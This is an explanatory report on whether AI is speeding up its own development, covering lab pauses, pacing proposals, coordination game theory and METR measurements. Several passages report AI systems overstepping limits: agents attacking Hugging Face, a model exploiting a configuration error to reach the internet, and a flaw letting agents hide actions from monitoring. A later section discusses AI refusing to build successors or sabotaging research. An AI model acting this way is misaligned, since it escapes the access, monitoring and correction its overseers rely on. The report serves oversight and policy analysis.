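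The wait would delay research less than the table suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 2.3 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the setback is 12.6 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when one model is far better than the last, which is also when people would most want time to examine it. The effect also depends heavily on what counts as a new model, since a company could make many small updates to an existing one.

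Delaying a public release does less to slow the loop. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower development. Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that keeps a model to itself loses revenue, but its researchers can still use the model, along with the chips that would otherwise have served customers.

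### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards. On 7 August it slowed development of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over such concerns.

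OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the two-week pause on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting new security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

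Later in September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments so that it could fix the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company resumed internal use of those models the same day. The pause therefore stopped both the training of OpenAI's most capable models and their use in research.

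OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and postponed the full internal deployment of another model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pre-training and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. He also said the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in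 November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, a company improving its models at twice the old pace would still have made as much progress that year as it used to make in about 680 days. AI may also shorten future pauses by doing some of the safety work, as OpenAI's agents did by searching for ways to escape.

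OpenAI said that it "incurred great cost" in making the changes. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than three hours' worth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, though the estimate doesn't include the cost of delaying research.

### Proposals and binding rules

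In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, "pacing" means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. It doesn't mean halting training. The essay, which links to a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", proposes three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
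- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

Embedded evaluators could check whether a company kept its promise to slow the loop, though they wouldn't slow it by themselves. Anthropic has given six METR researchers this kind of access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to do the same. In an earlier pilot review at OpenAI, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it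 had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. Evaluators therefore need the time and authority to check repairs as well as the access to find problems.

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the proposals become an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main parts:

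- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further

Few of these measures are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law makes a company wait before using a new model for research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, supports internal controls and outside auditing but is voluntary. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's and Anthropic's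 promises to host evaluators are also voluntary.

Amodei's proposals may have a better chance in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, when Democrats will have a majority, but President Trump could veto a bill. Others want much stronger limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for an agreement among the major powers to spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

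### Can a company afford to slow down?

A company that slows down alone may let its competitors overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had made caution part of its identity, so the change is good evidence that one company's promise is fragile.

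The two leading companies also disagreed in August about whether they needed to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back Astra, but Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's delay in November shows that competition doesn't rule out restraint. The delay is also consistent with the February policy, since a company that is ahead can wait without falling behind. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices,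 but that trying to lead also makes its competitors go faster.

Coordination could change these incentives. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) describes a scheme in which a developer would pause some of its work whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would pause related work too. The company that found the danger would then lose less ground to its competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that less formal, voluntary slowdowns will become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

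Whether verification is enough can depend on how much a company gains by racing alone. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Verification alone can't change that, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would. If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because an unsafe race also endangers the winner, a company does better by slowing down if it thinks its competitor is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Embedded evaluators could provide that confidence.

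Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. The law professor Peter Salib suggests in a footnote that it may be the second, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and that this may be somewhat easier to resolve (Salib 2024, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*).

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejects a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* calls Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety, which may make an agreement harder. The United States and China have at least agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents.

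### Would AI systems decline to build their successors?

Salib also argues that AI systems themselves might slow the loop. People worry that a more capable AI could pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and a less capable AI has the same reason to avoid creating one. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

An AI system might not avoid this conflict by giving its successor the same training goal, because training can produce a different goal from the one it rewards. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, as if they were valuable in themselves. A system also couldn't simply copy its own learned goals to its successor, because they would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows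 how to interpret. Even an exact copy could become a rival if the goal were something like "maximise the metal that I bend".

Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems. If alignment proved easier than improving AI, they would have no reason to wait, but people should then be able to align AI too.

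The argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals that a successor could threaten. Salib points out that GPT-4 could explain the danger, but a model can do that without having goals that would make it act on the explanation. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its research and development, so whatever goals it has don't keep it from helping to build its successor. This gives the prediction no support so far, though it doesn't show how more goal-directed systems would behave.

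Salib also expects an AI's goals to refer to itself by default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may be a counterexample, since Amodei describes them as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. If he is right, they put a shared aim above their own survival and would have had less reason to fear being replaced by a system with the same aim.

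Even a system with goals of its own might build a successor before alignment was completely solved. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of achieving its goal without a successor, while a successor that shared the goal would have a 90 per cent chance. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the successor shares the goal, building it raises the overall chance of success to 72 per cent. Holding back would be better only if the chance of shared goals fell below about 56 per cent.

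Salib accepts that people might push AI past human ability without an existing system's cooperation, and that they would probably stop running older models once they had better ones. A model would therefore gain little by refusing to help unless other models refused too. He thinks AI systems might coordinate better than people because they could reveal their code to each other or predict the behaviour of exact copies.

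AI models might sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. Their developer could mistake the resulting slowdown for ideas getting harder to find. It could check by comparing how well its models do on research that would make AI more capable and on equally difficult work that wouldn't.

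## Is AI-driven progress speeding up or slowing down so far?

Outsiders can't run that comparison, so they have to judge the feedback loop mainly by how fast AI models improve. If a limit were already holding the loop back, progress should be slowing. If the feedback were strong, progress should keep speeding up. If AI helps with research but the feedback is weak, progress should speed up for a while and then slow again, unless companies keep adding people and chips.

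Companies keep adding both, so fast progress doesn't prove that the feedback is strong. Burtsev points out that the feedback can be strong enough to amplify itself before anybody notices, so slow progress doesn't prove that it is weak. For example, if each gain is 5 per cent larger than the last and a round takes three months, the gains are only about 22 per cent larger after a year.

Feedback can also run between companies. Suppose a gain at one of two labs leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same lab and, through shared ideas and staff who change jobs, one 0.4 times as large at the other. Without the other lab, each lab's gains would shrink every round. But if both labs gain 1 per cent, each gains 1.1 per cent in the next round, so measuring only the feedback within each lab would miss the acceleration.

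### What the trends show

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up once and has been steady since. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In its data up to September 2026, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over those two years, progress neither slowed, as it would have if it had hit a limit, nor sped up further.

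The time horizon METR measures for AI models has grown faster in recent years, but the size of the acceleration depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, although the models hadn't changed.

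A tenfold increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore takes much less improvement than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Claude Opus 3 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in March 2024, so some of the later growth in task length may have needed little improvement in the models.

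The newest measurements are too imprecise to show a change of pace. The table gives METR's values as of 6 October 2026, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

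The upper end of the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is more than 11 times the lower end, a difference of three and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the interval spans 14 months of progress. METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It also has limited capacity and may skip some models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

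METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

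Cybersecurity fits the same pattern, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's results on hacking tasks were ahead of the earlier trend. If a limit is already slowing AI progress, it isn't visible in work that a program can check.

### How rising inputs can hide falling returns

A steady trend can also hide falling research productivity. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but research effort has to grow faster each year to sustain that rate. The last column divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

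| Year | Growth in research effort | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5-fold | 3-fold | 0.68 |
| 3 | 10-fold | 3-fold | 0.48 |

All three years look the same on a chart of efficiency, even though each doubling of effort brings less than half as much improvement by the third year as in the first. If the company then had to return to threefold growth in effort, progress would slow.

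Reinforcement learning may have had a similar effect on the time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, attributes the faster trend to rapid growth in the compute that companies use for this stage of training. The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their compute spending. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has also shared figures for how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. Such figures could help outsiders separate progress in pre-training from later gains.

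Spending on AI agents is growing quickly as well. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62 per cent from September. If research sped up over the same period, part of the speedup came from running more agents.

Combined figures for several companies can mislead in another way, because total growth can speed up just because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a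 year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

### How much faster are researchers with AI?

Researchers can also look for feedback by measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the results were hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

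Later figures are higher, but they come from people's own estimates. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, and Cunningham and colleagues give the reported productivity gain as 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about four times, according to the company's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely an overestimate.

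The 2025 trial shows how wrong such estimates can be. Its tools are out of date, so its 19 per cent slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) raised this problem in May when it reviewed another Anthropic staff survey. It also objected to the survey's sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents, which is within the range of METR's survey. These answers are also opinions, but researchers may think harder when they have to say what they would give up.

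### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

In an 11-week review that included about 15 interviews, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The finding relies on the models' scores because making individual researchers more productive doesn't necessarily improve models faster. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports.

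METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower figure helps explain how Anthropic could speed up while the best ECI score across all companies kept rising at about the same rate. METR also counted unreleased models, which the public trend leaves out. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

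METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR's central estimate for AI's contribution is also below twofold, so the two findings conflict less than headlines about a doubling suggest.

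Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says that much of what Anthropic removed from the report had more than one plausible interpretation. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

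Even if the pace of progress really doubled, that wouldn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but training compute could have kept growing at its old rate, and that growth would still be an outside input. One year of data is also too little to distinguish a single jump to twice the old pace from a pace that will keep doubling.

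### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for progress to accelerate by itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

If the return to research is 1 and each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points, the product of these two numbers and the fractional rise in research effort per ECI point is above 1 only if that rise is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

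A simpler argument gives the same threshold. Research effort has tripled each year, and the algorithms it produced have added about seven ECI points a year. Without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort to keep up that pace. Each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 17 per cent, compounded over the seven points. The 15 per cent threshold is the same rate without compounding.

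Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has published that measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate over a longer period. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, as the Mythos Preview survey suggests, each point added about 9 per cent. To meet the condition, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

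### Testing the calibration

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. It assumes that the staff's estimate is accurate and that human work is the only input to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs and compute the rest, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 1. Each ECI point then adds about 3 per cent. The figure also combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with a 16-point gap between two other models.

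Cunningham and colleagues outline another method, which they don't use for their headline figure, and it also suggests that the feedback is weak. They estimate that one extra ECI point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those researchers. If the share is 20 per cent, each point raises total effort by about 3 to 6 per cent. Even if a point is worth 35 per cent more researchers, the share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold.

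AI companies don't publish that share, but it is probably rising fast. The share of research compute that OpenAI uses to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. An increase that large would take a company from 0.3 per cent to 30 per cent. The feedback can therefore get stronger even if a one-point improvement in a model is worth no more than before.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. For example, if AI made research 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the gain per point would rise from about 4 per cent to almost 18 per cent, which is just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

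The threshold is more robust than it looks. It falls to about 7 per cent with the higher return to research of about 2.1, which assumes tenfold algorithmic progress a year, and the loop would then already pass at 9 per cent. But at a slope of 6.5, tenfold progress would add 15 ECI points a year. That equals the whole recent rise in the best score and leaves none of it to be explained by the huge growth in training compute. If better algorithms instead added 6 to 10 points a year, as Ho and colleagues' results suggest, the threshold would be between 11 and 18 per cent.

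The assumption of steady growth is harder to defend. If companies add large numbers of AI researchers, effort jumps at once but algorithms improve with a delay, so dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort makes the return look too low. If research effort were now growing fivefold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the calculation would give a return of 0.68 and a threshold of about 23 per cent, but both figures could change once the added effort had improved the algorithms.

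The calibration therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that average feedback between early 2025 and mid-2026 was probably too weak to sustain acceleration. In a note for METR, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Newer survey results, if accurate, suggest stronger feedback. In the autumn, Anthropic staff reported a roughly 12-fold gain, about twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled between the two models, the condition would hold as long as the models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. If only the human third of research had become twice as productive, the models would have to be less than 1.5 points apart.

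### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real research. Benchmarks need tasks that can be marked by a program or against a fixed standard, so they leave out much of the vague, messy work that people do. Naam compared forecasts based on METR's horizon with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

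OpenAI's own figures give each side something to work with. They show how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls with task length along the S-shaped curve that METR uses, the 50 per cent horizon rose from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it applies results from long tasks to much shorter ones, but it shows how both sides could be right, since agents may have learned to finish many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR's values for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show a similar gap, with the 50 per cent horizon rising 2.4-fold and the 80 per cent horizon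 1.4-fold.

The reliability of AI agents matters to the feedback loop because someone has to find their mistakes. OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

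Success rates on real tasks could understate improvement because, as agents get better, employees may give them harder tasks that take people the same amount of time. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Naam argued earlier that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15 per cent is less than twice 9 per cent. But if human work is only a third of research, each point adds about 3 per cent and the gap is about fivefold. Naam's lower figure is therefore plausible for the period the calibration covers, but a fivefold gap could close quickly if companies spend far more of their research budgets on running AI.

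### The case for a stronger loop

Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In May, Clark, his colleague at Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor without people existing by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Both have seen unpublished results, but they also help run a company whose value depends partly on expectations of rapid progress.

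Some public evidence suggests that AI could speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. Much of the work of improving algorithms is optimisation. But the same models do badly on complex debugging problems, and agents working alone on one algorithm may make quick gains and then run out of easy improvements.

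Nearly every measure of how much AI contributes to research rose during 2026, so Amodei and Clark have good grounds for saying that the feedback is getting stronger, but less evidence that it is strong enough. Heavy use of AI shows that researchers find it valuable, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much more valuable each new model is than the last.

### Forecasts of acceleration

The main forecasts concern different events, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

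| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR, August 2025 | effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | the same | 8% (median) |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | software alone brings more than three years' progress in one year | about 60%, if AI has fully automated AI research |

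Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, and the experts may have been too cautious. Since ECI points track multiples of effective compute, METR's figure of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic's effective compute is growing almost twice as fast as before. That would put Anthropic nearly halfway to a threefold acceleration, more than two years before the deadline. But METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

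Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent figure does not cover when, or whether, full automation will happen, because their Forethought model starts once AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The model assumes that people no longer slow the work, even to check that it is safe. It also sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so a shortage of experiments never puts a ceiling on research. However, it assumes that no chips are added after automation, which would make it too conservative if companies kept adding them.

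If we accept both Clark's forecast and Davidson and Houlden's, there is a 36 per cent chance that AI becomes able to build its successor by the end of 2028 and then brings more than three years' progress in one year. This assumes that the AI Clark describes would meet Davidson and Houlden's much more specific starting condition, and that companies would use it without long pauses. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

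METR's result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to thezvi. Thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The estimates he cites rise from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a Claude Haiku system card, and then to METR's 1.9. But the last increase came from adding unreleased models, so it doesn't show that research sped up between the two estimates.
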